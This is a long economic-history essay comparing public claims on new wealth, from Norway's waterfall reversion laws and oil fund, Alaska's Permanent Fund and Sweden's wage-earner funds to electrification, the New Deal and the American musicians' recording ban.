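The Populists demanded public ownership of American railroads after private companies had built them, and never got it. By contrast, Norway's parliament began restricting private purchases of waterfalls in 1906, just as large-scale hydroelectric industry was starting, and public bodies now own 88% of the country's hydropower. Norway and Alaska later claimed much of their oil income and put part of it into public funds that still exist. Sweden's unions tried in the 1970s to acquire a growing share of established companies, but won only a much weaker scheme, which a new government abolished within a decade. The early claims did better than Sweden's late one, but they were also claims on natural resources, which may be easier to claim than companies.

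### How waterfalls became valuable

For centuries, Norwegian waterfalls powered little more than the sawmills and grain mills beside them. Generators could turn the same falling water into electricity, and by 1900 factories were using huge amounts of electricity to make products such as carbide and aluminium. Sending power over long distances was expensive, so companies built their factories near the falls, which made steep rivers in remote valleys good industrial sites.

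Norsk Hydro, founded in 1905 and controlled at first by foreign investors, used electricity to make fertiliser. Its 145-megawatt power station at Rjukan, completed in 1911, was by far the largest hydropower station in the world, according to *Power for Generations*, a history from the state-owned power company Statkraft. Factories like Norsk Hydro's employed few people and exported nearly everything they made, so most Norwegians stood to gain little from them.

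Norwegian landowners also owned the rivers running through their land and could sell the rights to anyone. Norway had little capital of its own, and by 1906 foreign investors owned more than three-quarters of its developed waterfalls. Other buyers wanted the rights only to resell them. In 1899 the industrialist Ragnvald Blakstad paid 6,500 kroner for rights to the falls at Ålfoten, in western Norway. In 1918 he sold them to a power company run by local authorities for 900,000 kroner, almost 140 times as much. Wartime inflation explains only a small part of the rise.

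Most of Blakstad's profit was economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in use. The water would have kept falling even if he had earned nothing. Ålfoten is an extreme case, but it illustrates how much the public could pay to recover a resource after its value had risen.

Norwegians were well placed to object to foreign purchases. All men could vote in parliamentary elections from 1898, and women from 1913. Norway had left its union with Sweden only in 1905, so the purchases looked like a threat to its new independence.

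### The laws of 1906, 1909 and 1917

In the spring of 1906, a leading newspaper reported that Swedes and other foreigners were secretly buying waterfalls through companies with Norwegian names. Within days, the Norwegian government wrote a temporary law, known as the Panic Law. According to the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2007), foreign investors and all limited companies now needed a licence, or concession, to buy a waterfall.

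The Panic Law gave the government control over purchases but did not ban them. Arbeidsdepartementet's *Meddelte Vasdragskoncessioner* (1915), an official list of early licences, records that in May 1906 the government let a foreign firm, the Sun Gas Company, lease power from the Tysse falls. The company later made carbide there under another name.

In 1909 parliament added reversion (*hjemfall*), the rule that made the Norwegian system unusual. A private licence would run for a fixed term, after which the waterfall, the dams and the power station passed to the state without compensation. Reversion applied to foreigners and to all companies until the 1917 law extended it to Norwegian individuals as well. That law also limited private licences to 60 years, but municipalities could hold theirs indefinitely.

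The public received some of the benefits before the 60 years were up. Under the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy's *Act relating to acquisition of waterfalls, mines and other real property etc* (1917), as amended up to 2004, licence holders must offer up to 10% of their power to local municipalities and counties at a price close to the average cost of production. They also pay annual fees to the state and the local authorities. If a station produced 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and this price were 0.10 kroner per kilowatt-hour below the market price, the local authorities could buy up to 10 million kilowatt-hours and save up to 1 million kroner a year.

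Nearly everyone agreed on controlling foreign buyers, but favouring public owners over private Norwegian ones was much more controversial. Conservatives wanted little state interference. Liberals and radicals, whose side included Gunnar Knudsen, a shipbuilder who was twice prime minister, distrusted big industry. Tonne (1983), in *Energy Policy*, describes reversion as a practical compromise. The state lacked the money to build power stations, so it let private investors build them and profit from them for decades while keeping the long-term claim for itself. Tonne was a senior official in the energy ministry and had reason to speak well of the policy, but his explanation fits the law's terms.

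Opponents took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that reversion was expropriation without the full compensation the constitution required. The court rejected the argument in 1918 by four votes to three. In the United States, *Pollock* had gone against the income tax by an equally narrow margin. The Norwegian majority reasoned that investors had accepted reversion as a condition of their licences, so the state was not seizing property they already owned. This reasoning would not have covered a law that took power stations from owners who had not agreed to reversion beforehand.

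### What reversion costs an investor

Suppose a power station earns 10 million kroner a year after running costs and repairs, and could do so for ever. Ignore inflation. An investor who wants a return of 5% a year would value permanent ownership at

10 million ÷ 0.05 = 200 million kroner

With a 60-year licence, the investor loses only the income from year 61 onwards. At the start of the licence, that distant income is worth

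200 million ÷ 1.05^60 ≈ 10.7 million kroner

Reversion therefore makes the project about 5% less valuable to the investor at the outset, and gives the state a station worth 200 million kroner 60 years later. If the state is more patient and discounts future income at 3% a year, the income after year 60 is worth about 57 million kroner to it at the outset, more than five times what the investor gives up.

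The cost to the owner grows as the term runs down, as the EFTA Court noted. The station in this example would sell for 38% less than a permanently owned one with 20 years left, and 61% less with 10 years left. An owner at that point has little reason to install a turbine built to last 40 years. The law requires owners to hand over their stations in working order, but not to improve them. Later amendments let a company with less than 25 years left negotiate an early reversion and buy the station back for another 50 years. This restored the incentive to invest but postponed public ownership.

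### Why most hydropower is public

By 2004 reversion itself had transferred only about ten power stations to the state at the end of a full term, and the state sold most of those to public companies. In 2007 the reversion rules covered about 7% of Norway's hydropower capacity, while public bodies already owned about 88%.

Most of the public share came from municipalities that built their own stations. They began building in the 1890s, before any concession law, partly because private investors saw little profit in supplying scattered households. By 1924 local authorities owned 394 of the 410 main installations supplying the public. The concession laws strengthened the municipalities' position by giving them licences that never expired. The laws also discouraged them from selling, since a private buyer would get only a time-limited licence and so would pay less.

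Statkraft thinks the laws probably discouraged some private investment, but says there is too little evidence to tell how much. Electrification still went ahead, and by the early 1920s more than 60% of Norwegians had electricity at home, compared with about 40% of Canadians and Americans.

The most serious later challenge came from European trade law. In 2007 the EFTA Court ruled that Norway was unjustifiably restricting foreign investors by giving permanent licences only to its own public companies. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which brought the case, the judges found the law inconsistent with its stated aim of public ownership, partly because early reversion let private owners stay on. Norway could have complied by treating private companies better, but that August it issued a decree to keep hydropower in public hands, as the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy announced in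 *The right of reversion* (2007). Since 2008, new waterfall licences have gone only to public bodies or to companies in which they hold at least two-thirds of the capital and votes, according to Energifakta Norge's *Ownership in the energy sector*. *Ownership of Power Plants* (2026), from the energy regulator NVE, puts foreign ownership of hydropower at 8% and private Norwegian ownership at 4%.

### From waterfalls to oil

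Offshore drilling raised a similar question in the 1960s. Oil companies became interested in the North Sea after a large gas discovery in the Netherlands in 1959. Norway proclaimed sovereignty over its part of the seabed in May 1963, and three weeks later a new law gave the state the sole right to the resources under it. The Phillips Petroleum Company made the first major discovery, the Ekofisk field, in December 1969, more than six years after the state had claimed those resources.

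Norway reused the main features of its hydropower policy for oil. The state owned the resource, private companies needed time-limited licences, and foreign capital was welcome on terms the government set. Tonne notes that the 1963 law, unlike the concession laws, caused little political or constitutional dispute. Nobody had owned the oil before, so no farmer lost a chance to sell it and no company had to give it up.

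Norway decided later how to split the proceeds. In the first licensing round, in 1965, the state took no ownership share because it needed to attract companies to a seabed that might contain no oil. From 1969, its agreements with licence holders gave it a stake in any commercial discovery. In 1972, parliament voted unanimously to set up a state oil company, Statoil, which then received at least half of each new licence.

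Norway introduced its special tax on oil profits in 1975, after world oil prices had soared. Anne Margrethe Brigham and Jonathon Moses, in a 2021 article that Doucet translates in *Norway, the Once and Future Georgist Kingdom*, put the combined tax rate at 78%, made up of the ordinary 22% corporate tax and a 56% tax on resource rent. On a taxable profit of 100 million kroner, a company keeps 22 million. Because companies can deduct their costs, the state in effect bears most of the expense of a failed well and takes most of the profit from a successful one. This helps explain why companies still drill despite the high tax rate.

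Norway's parliament set up a fund for the oil money in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996, 25 years after production began. The fund is now the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or roughly 3.9 million kroner for each resident. Most of its growth now comes from investment returns. NBIM's *The investments*, a report from the fund's manager, records an accounting return of 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026 and 89 billion in new money.

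Norway's government may spend about 3% of the fund in a typical year through the ordinary budget, so the gains reach citizens as public services and lower taxes rather than as cheques.

### Alaska's fund and dividend

Alaska also owned its oil before anyone knew how much there was. When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it select about 100 million acres of federal land, and state officials chose land at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast. Oil companies announced a huge discovery there in 1968. The next year the state earned $900 million, several times its annual budget, from selling drilling leases, and it spent the money within a few years.

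Many Alaskans thought the state had wasted an earlier windfall, which helped Governor Jay Hammond win support for saving part of the next one. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, voters approved a constitutional amendment by about two to one. The amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and lease income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

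Hammond wanted residents to receive some of the fund's earnings directly, partly so that they would defend it against politicians. His first plan paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in June 1982. The state then paid every eligible resident, including children, the same $1,000.

Alaskans did defend the dividend in 1999, when 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, even though state law sets a formula for it. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value each year and divided the money between public services and dividends, so a larger dividend leaves less for services.

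Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive the 2026 dividend of $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). After inflation, $1,000 buys less than a third of what it did in 1982. The fund has kept growing. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that it had reached $91.9 billion and supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts the latest annual draw at $4 billion, of which the $1,000 dividends would take about 15%.

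Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports this, since losing $1,000 per person costs a family of four 8% of a $50,000 income but only 1% of a $400,000 income. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so it has no easy way to raise the same money mainly from the rich. But poorer families also rely on the schools and health care that the money pays for.

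Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which depends on ordinary law. This difference largely explains why the fund grew as the dividend shrank.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden's main union federation, LO, took up the question of ownership because of its success in setting wages. The LO economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner had designed a policy in which unions sought equal pay for similar work across the economy, regardless of the employer's profits. Weak firms had to modernise or close, and the government helped their workers retrain and move to stronger firms.

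As an awkward side effect, the policy benefited firms with the best technology the most. Suppose each worker adds 110 kronor of value an hour at one factory and 150 at another, before labour costs. If a national agreement sets the wage at 100 kronor, the first factory keeps 10 kronor per worker each hour and the second keeps 50. A union bargaining only with the second factory might have won a wage of 125. In that case, its members' restraint for the sake of equal pay gave the owners an extra 25 kronor per worker each hour. Shares in the firms that gained the most belonged mainly to a small number of wealthy families and institutions.

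The metalworkers' union raised the problem at LO's congress in 1971, and LO asked Meidner for a solution. In 1975 he proposed that all but the smaller companies should issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds that the unions would control. Companies would lose no cash, because the money would stay in the business. But the existing owners' part of each company would shrink. If profits are a fraction *r* of the value of a company's shares, the original owners' part after *n* years is

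1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × *r*)^*n*

The original shareholders' stake falls to half after about 35 years with profits of 10%, or about 18 years with profits of 20%. The most profitable companies would pass to the funds soonest, as Meidner intended.

LO's congress adopted a version of the plan in June 1976. The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, had not agreed to it and spent that year's election campaign on the defensive. They lost power in September after governing for 44 years. Nuclear power was also a major issue, so the plan was not the only reason for their defeat. While the party was in opposition, it and LO weakened the plan repeatedly. Employers campaigned hard against even the weaker versions, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm.

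The Social Democrats returned to office in 1982 and passed a law in December 1983 that created five regional funds, financed by a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. The funds had to buy their shares on the market, no fund could hold 8% or more of the votes in a listed company, and they would receive no new money after 1990. The law left out the automatic transfer of ownership that was central to Meidner's plan. A centre-right government took office in October 1991, parliament voted that December to abolish the funds, and their wind-up began in 1992. Much of the money went to research foundations.

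Hardly anyone missed the Swedish funds after they were abolished. Meidner had wanted collective ownership, so no individual held shares or received a payment, and abolishing the funds took nothing visible from any household. Alaska's legislature, by contrast, has to explain every dividend cut to hundreds of thousands of people who notice it in their bank accounts.

### Timing or natural resources?

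Comparing Norwegian waterfalls with Swedish companies can't separate the effect of timing from the difference between a resource and a company. Comparing claims within Norway is more useful, because several concerned natural resources but came at different stages.

| Claim | Were private investors already established? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfalls that companies bought after the 1909 law | No | Reversion without compensation |
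| Waterfalls that companies had developed before it | Yes | Exempt until sold to another private owner |
| Oil under the seabed, 1963 | No | State ownership with little dispute |
| Salmon farms, 2022–23 | Yes | A 25% tax on rent, after the government proposed 40% |

These cases support timing as the explanation. Parliament treated two similar waterfalls differently because one already had a power station. Fish farming is especially informative because companies make large profits from a limited number of sites in public waters. Brigham and Moses, in the article that Doucet translated, complained in 2021 that Norway had abandoned its tradition by letting private companies keep the rents from salmon and wind power. Parliament has since taxed both at 25%, compared with the 56% that Brigham and Moses reported for oil. Being natural is evidently not enough to make a resource easy to claim. However,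 oil has been far more profitable than wind, so acting late does not explain the whole gap in rates.

Norway took little of the oil income in 1965 and far more once it knew what the seabed held, including from companies that were already producing. It could do so because it had established early that it owned the oil and had kept the power to change the tax. The oil case therefore also complicates the idea that the public must secure its share at the beginning.

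The evidence on companies is thinner. None of these countries tried to give the public a share of all its new firms before private shareholders were established, so nobody knows whether an early version of Meidner's plan would have lasted. Acting earlier also wouldn't have removed the differences between companies and waterfalls. A company can move abroad, and its profits depend partly on continued investment by people who expect a return, whereas a waterfall stays where it is and keeps producing whoever owns it. Norway's laws fell heavily on foreigners, who couldn't vote there, while Meidner's plan threatened Sweden's largest shareholders, who were Swedes with money and a strong employers' organisation. Any public claim on AI companies would face most of the same difficulties.

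A state that was willing to pay could still buy shares in privately owned companies. Norway's government bought a majority of Norsk Hydro's shares in 1971. Sweden set up a pension fund in 1974 to buy shares in companies, and it outlived the wage-earner funds. By 2017 Norway's oil fund held about 1.3% of the value of all the world's listed companies. It had bought these shares on the open market with income from oil resources that the state had claimed in 1963.

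## Electrification, strikes and the New Deal, 1900–1945

Electricity helped Swedish unions strike for higher wages in the 1910s. American factories electrified in the same period, yet American unions lost members in the 1920s, and Congress gave them strong legal protection only after the Great Depression began. Some of the American reforms of 1933–38 dealt directly with the profits from electricity, but the most important ones, on unions and social insurance, owed much more to the Depression than to electrification.

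### Strikes along Sweden's power lines

Sweden had no coal of its own, so it had good reason to use its rivers for power. Between 1908 and 1916, the state opened the country's three largest hydroelectric stations. The share of parishes connected to a power grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% in 1916.

Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, tested whether electricity led to strikes in 2,470 parishes. Comparing parishes with and without electricity could mislead, because power lines may have gone first to industrial towns where strikes were common anyway. The researchers therefore focused on the Western Line, which the state designed to connect the power stations at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east. The stations had to be near large waterfalls, and 192 parishes got power largely because they lay between the two sites. In 1900, these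 parishes had workforces about the same size as those of other parishes, and strikes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

After connection, the number of strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. The first figure sounds smaller than it is, because the researchers measured the logarithm of one plus the number of strikes. The average parish had about 0.3 strikes in the period around 1900, so the effect was roughly

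0.11 × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.14 extra strikes per parish

or nearly half as many again.

Most of the extra strikes were what Molinder and his co-authors call offensive strikes, in which workers wanted a pay rise. Offensive strikes rose by almost 10%, and defensive strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by 3%. Only two strikes in the whole dataset openly opposed new technology. The labour force in connected parishes grew by about 11%. Strikes increased in industry and services but not significantly in farming, where electric threshing could replace hired labourers. England's threshing-machine riots had been worst where labourers had few other jobs to go to, whereas Sweden's strikes increased most in parishes that were already industrial, where employers probably had more trouble replacing workers.

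Electricity could have strengthened these workers in two ways. It increased firms' demand for them, and firms that had bought expensive machinery lost more when that machinery stood idle. But power lines other than the Western Line had no detectable effect on strikes, which weakens the case that electricity itself made the difference. The sector-level estimates for offensive and defensive strikes also overlap too much to distinguish statistically.

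The study counts strikes whether or not workers won them. In 1909 more than 300,000 Swedish workers joined a general strike and lost, and many unions were weak for years afterwards. Workers did better in the 1920s, when real wages grew quickly and returns shifted from capital towards labour. *Pollution and Mortality* (2024) attributes part of that shift to shorter working hours. Parliament had passed an eight-hour day law in 1919, soon after the revolutions in Russia and Germany and while Sweden was extending the vote to all adults, so electricity was at most one of several causes.

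### Electric motors in American factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so every machine had to stand near a shaft. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in order of production, so that materials moved straight through the building. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, according to *Engines of Power* (2021). By 1930 the figure was almost 80%.

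Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate that moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Energy was at most 3% of production costs, so a better layout could save far more than cheaper power. He followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and compared each mill before and after it electrified. Output per worker rose by 10% relative to mills that did not electrify. Pay rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and 3.5% for the best-paid women, but did not change for the worst-paid of either sex.

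In other North Carolina industries, electrified factories paid 16% more on average and produced over 30% more per worker, so labour's share of output was lower. These factories may have been better run to begin with. When Damron followed 1,140 of them from 1915 to 1920, the effects were smaller and the fall in labour's share was no longer statistically significant.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found a similar early fall in labour's share across large American cities. They compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near hydroelectric stations and far from them. Productivity rose quickly near the stations, but employment rose only in local industries made up of small firms. They suggest that large firms with less competition kept more of the savings instead of cutting prices and expanding.

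Researchers disagree about which workers gained. Damron found that skilled workers gained more, while Fiszbein et al. found that factories near hydropower hired relatively more low-skilled workers and fewer craftsmen. In Sweden, the share of medium-skilled jobs grew.

Damron reviews estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity nationwide from 1919 to 1929. Between 1923 and 1929, output per hour in manufacturing grew by roughly a third, but hourly pay grew by only about 8%, while consumer prices were almost flat. The economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate from tax returns that the top 1% of Americans received about 15% of all income, including capital gains, in 1920 and about 24% in 1928. Much of that rise came from a stock market boom, so it does not measure the profits from electricity.

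American workers had little power to claim a larger share of the gains. Union membership fell from about 5 million in 1920 to about 3.5 million in 1929. Courts often ordered strikers back to work, and employers could make workers promise not to join a union. In 1929 textile workers in Gastonia, North Carolina, lost a strike against low pay and the "stretch-out", which made each worker tend more machines. Sweden's main employers' organisation, by contrast, had accepted collective bargaining fairly early. The difference suggests that electricity helped workers mainly where they already had unions that employers would negotiate with.

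The Depression then removed much of any advantage workers had gained from growing demand for labour. The economist Miguel Morin studied concrete manufacturers, which sell locally and so can't easily move to where power is cheap. He found that cheaper electricity reduced the industry's demand for workers without raising its output, and that the effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was worse.

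### How utility holding companies worked

Electricity companies also made large profits. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and a small group of investors could control a huge business by stacking several holding companies on top of one another.

Suppose an operating company has power stations and lines worth $100 million. It raised half the money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares without votes and a quarter from ordinary shares with votes. Half of the voting shares, costing $12.5 million, are in practice enough to control it. Now let a holding company own that $12.5 million stake and nothing else, and raise its money in the same proportions. Control of the holding company costs an eighth of $12.5 million, or about $1.6 million. With a second holding company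 on top, the cost is

$100 million × (1/8)³ ≈ $195,000

The arrangement also magnified losses. If the operating company earns $7 million a year and owes $4 million to its bondholders and preferred shareholders, $3 million is left for the ordinary shareholders. If earnings fall to $4 million, nothing is left, and the holding companies above it have no income to pay their own debts. In 1932 the group built by Samuel Insull, a Chicago utility owner, collapsed in this way and ruined many small investors.

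Insull had called for state regulation in 1898. In 1907, Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate electricity companies, and most other states followed. A commission typically protected a company from competitors and let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its property. This made the company's bonds safer, so it could borrow at lower interest rates. It also weakened the case for city-owned power. Norway had restricted private buyers of waterfalls before most of its hydropower was built, but American regulators mostly accepted private ownership and tried to limit profits.

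Holding companies got around the limits by selling management and engineering services to the local companies they controlled, often at high prices. The local companies could count these fees as costs and recover them from customers. A state commission had little power over a parent company in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that states could not regulate the price of electricity sold wholesale across their borders, much as it had ruled on railroad charges in 1886.

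This comes close to entrenchment, since the owners had helped shape the rules that protected them. Customers still gained, as the average household price of electricity fell from about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 6 cents in 1930. But the companies saw little profit in supplying farms, and only about 10% of farms had electricity in 1930, when most city homes had it.

### Five measures, 1933–38

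| Measure | Did it share gains from electricity? | Did it answer the slump? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority, 1933 | Yes, through cheap public power | Partly, by creating jobs | Still federally owned |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | Partly, by restricting owners' control and fees | Partly, after the failures of 1932 | Congress repealed it in 2005 |
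| Rural electrification, 1935–36 | Yes, by extending power to farms | Partly, by creating jobs | The Department of Agriculture still lends for rural power |
| Wagner Act, 1935 | Only through factory wages | Yes | In force, but Congress restricted unions in 1947 |
| Social Security Act, 1935 | No | Yes | In force and much larger |

Counting from 1919, when motors supplied just over half of factory power, the lag was between 14 and 17 years.

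### Public power and rural electrification

The proposal behind the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was older than the Depression. Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted the federal government to run a dam it had begun at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War. Congress passed bills to do this in 1928 and 1931, but the Republican presidents Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover blocked them. By the time Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. He signed a much larger version of the plan that May. Electrical technology had changed little since Hoover's veto two years earlier, so the slump and the election explain the timing better than technology does.

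The TVA's job was to control floods, generate electricity and develop the economy in seven southeastern states, according to Technology's Stories. It charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month, when the national average was about 5.5 cents. A household using 50 kilowatt-hours a month would have saved about $15 a year compared with that average. In 1939 the TVA, together with local governments and cooperatives, bought a private holding company's Tennessee electricity business for $78.6 million instead of seizing it.

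The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that the TVA's investments led to lasting growth in the region's manufacturing jobs, while gains in farm jobs disappeared after the subsidies ended. They also concluded that the benefits from clustering industry there came largely at the expense of other regions. The new reservoirs forced tens of thousands of people to move, and tenant farmers received no payment for the land they had worked.

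The break-up clause of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required most private utility groups to shrink to a single connected system and allowed at most two layers of holding companies above an operating company. The companies lobbied hard against the bill. A Senate investigation found that they had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in people's names without their consent. A Senate motion to remove the break-up clause failed by one vote, and Congress passed a softened version. Regulators enforced it slowly, but the number of registered holding companies fell from more than 200 in the late 1930s to about 20 by the late 1950s.

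The Act dealt with profits that electricity had created, although the companies were not discredited until the failures of 1932. It redistributed corporate power more than wealth, because shareholders generally kept a claim on the separated businesses, and any savings on fees reached customers only if state commissions passed them on.

Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in 1935, and Congress made it permanent the next year. Its two aims, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*, were to create jobs and to make rural areas more prosperous. The REA lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers set up to build their own lines. It had lent more than $277 million by 1940. The cost of building a mile of line fell from about $2,000 to $600 by 1939, according to MinnPost (2017).

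About 30% of American farms had electricity in 1940, three times the share in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2015) tracked counties through the 1930s to isolate the effect of the Rural Electrification Administration's loans. The loans raised crop output and productivity and helped prevent a fall in land values. Their effects outside farming were much smaller. Borrowers eventually repaid nearly all of the money, so the programme cost taxpayers little.

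*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) finds that the spread of the grid from 1930 to 1960 raised farmland values. Higher land values benefit landowners, but many southern farmers were tenants, and their landlords could raise the rent after the power line arrived. Even so, rural electrification is the clearest American case here of a government spreading the benefits of a new technology to people private companies had passed over.

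### The Wagner Act and Social Security

The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions. Employers could no longer fire workers for joining one, and had to bargain with a union that a majority of the workers chose. A new National Labor Relations Board could hold elections and order employers to comply. The Act followed a wave of large strikes in 1934 and big Democratic gains in that year's congressional elections. Congress argued in the Act's opening section that weak unions held down wages and purchasing power, which worsened "recurrent business depressions". It was responding to the slump rather than to electrification.

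Electrified mass production did matter once workers tried to use the new right. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied a few General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, that supplied parts to factories across the country, and much of the company's production stopped. Molinder and his co-authors describe this kind of leverage, in which closely linked production makes a strike more costly. But politics decided whether the strikers could keep that leverage. Michigan's new Democratic governor refused to have troops evict them, and General Motors recognised the union in February 1937. The Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act that April by five votes to four.

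The Social Security Act of 1935 had even less to do with electricity. Bank failures had destroyed many older people's savings, and a popular movement led by a California doctor, Francis Townsend, was demanding $200 a month for everyone over 60. The Act offered much less. From 1937, workers and employers each paid 1% of the first $3,000 of the worker's annual wages into a federal pension scheme. The Act also set up state-run unemployment insurance and gave states grants to help poor older people and children. Congress did not add disability insurance until 1956.

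As in Bismarck's Germany, workers paid much of the cost of Social Security themselves. The scheme redistributed most to the first retirees, because they had contributed for only a few years. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly pension in 1940, had paid $24.75 in contributions. Her pension began at $22.54 a month, and she lived until 1975.

Neither the Wagner Act nor the main insurance schemes covered farm labourers or domestic servants. This and other exclusions left about two-thirds of Black workers outside the pension scheme, although most of the excluded workers were white. Roosevelt needed the votes of southern Democrats, whose states depended on cheap Black labour. Treasury officials also warned that payroll taxes would be hard to collect from farms and private homes. Historians disagree about which reason mattered more. Congress brought most farm and domestic workers into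 the pension scheme in the 1950s, but the Wagner Act still excludes them.

### Unions and American inequality

The New Deal did not quickly make incomes more equal. Piketty and Saez estimate that the top tenth of Americans received about 45% of income throughout the 1930s, and that their share fell to about a third during the Second World War.

Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, measured how much of the decline unions could explain. The government did not regularly survey individuals about union membership until 1973, so they used about 980,000 responses to opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, from 1936 onwards. Between 11% and 15% of households had a union member in 1937–40, and the share roughly doubled by 1945. Union households' incomes were 10–20% higher than those of similar non-union households. The advantage was larger for less-educated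 people and, from the mid-1940s, for non-white people, who were also more likely to be in unions in the middle of the century.

They then estimated how unequal incomes would have been if union households had earned what similar non-union households did. By this method, unions account for 23% of the fall between 1936 and 1968 in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Comparisons over time give 14–17% using state figures and 35% using national figures. The national comparison can include unions' effects on non-union pay and on politics, but it is also the most likely to pick up the effects of other changes at the time.

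To get closer to the causal effect of unions on the distribution of income, Farber and colleagues used two policies as instrumental variables. The Wagner Act brought in more new union members in some states than in others. During the war, the National War Labor Board let unions automatically enrol new workers at firms with defence contracts, so states with more contracts gained more members. Using both policies, they estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in union membership reduced the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised labour's share by 3.3 points.

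The Wagner Act results on their own are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The Second World War results are stronger, but war production could have raised factory workers' pay even without unions, and wage controls and steep wartime taxes were also reducing inequality. The Korean War provides a check, because much the same states received defence contracts in 1950–53 but the government did not require the contractors to accept unions. States with more of these contracts had no larger increase in union membership and no larger fall in inequality than other states.

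## Postwar automation in the United States, 1942–1972

In August 1942 American musicians stopped making records because their union believed records were putting live musicians out of work. The record companies eventually agreed to pay for free concerts. Over the next two decades, coal miners and West Coast dockers also won payments as new machinery changed their industries. All three groups had strong unions that could stop production, and New Deal labour law protected their right to organise. Most American workers had no union. A national guaranteed income, a cash payment that sets a floor under every household's income, might have covered them. The closest Congress came was a plan for families with children, which passed the House but not the Senate.

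### The musicians' recording ban

Cinemas dismissed their orchestras when sound films spread in the late 1920s, and radio stations could play records instead of hiring bands. The 1909 copyright law gave composers a right over recordings of their music but performers none (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022). James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, therefore tried to control records by ordering the union's members not to make them.

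The companies had stockpiled recordings, and they made some new hits by backing singers with vocal groups instead of bands. But Decca Records settled in September 1943, and its larger rivals, RCA Victor and Columbia, then had to compete with its new releases. In October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban, but Petrillo refused. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in the next month. RCA Victor's recording manager said the only alternative was to abandon the record business, according to Stone (1944), in *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits*.

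The companies paid the union a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record and two cents on a $2 record, so the formula was roughly

payment = 1% × retail price × number of records sold

A 50-cent record that sold a million copies would have brought the union $5,000. The union collected about $4.5 million this way and divided it among some 700 local branches, which hired musicians to play free concerts.

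In 1947 Congress banned most payments from employers to unions in the Taft-Hartley Act, and the record companies stopped paying the musicians' union. Musicians refused to record for most of 1948. They went back after the two sides agreed to send the money to an independent trustee, who would spend it on free concerts. Shareholders in the record companies sued, but Gignoux (1959), in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, ruled that the new fund was legal. According to his judgment, the companies had paid in more than $23 million over ten years. The trustee had spent nearly $16 million of it on 1.35 million payments to musicians, averaging about $12 each.

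The American Federation of Musicians says that when the fund began, it was the largest single employer of live musicians in the world. But a musician paid $12 for a concert had earned one evening's pay, which could hardly replace a permanent job in a theatre orchestra.

The musicians who gave up work during the bans mostly did not get the money. Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), by a former session player, calls Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians. They were on strike for about a third of the 1940s, and their royalties went to concert players across the country, most of whom earned their living outside music. In 1958 a group of Los Angeles studio musicians formed a rival union and won the right to bargain for their own field. The federation brought them back in 1961 by agreeing that half of the money due to the fund would go to the musicians who played on the records.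 Petrillo's system shared the gains unusually widely, but it depended on sacrifices by a small group who had reason to want the money for themselves.

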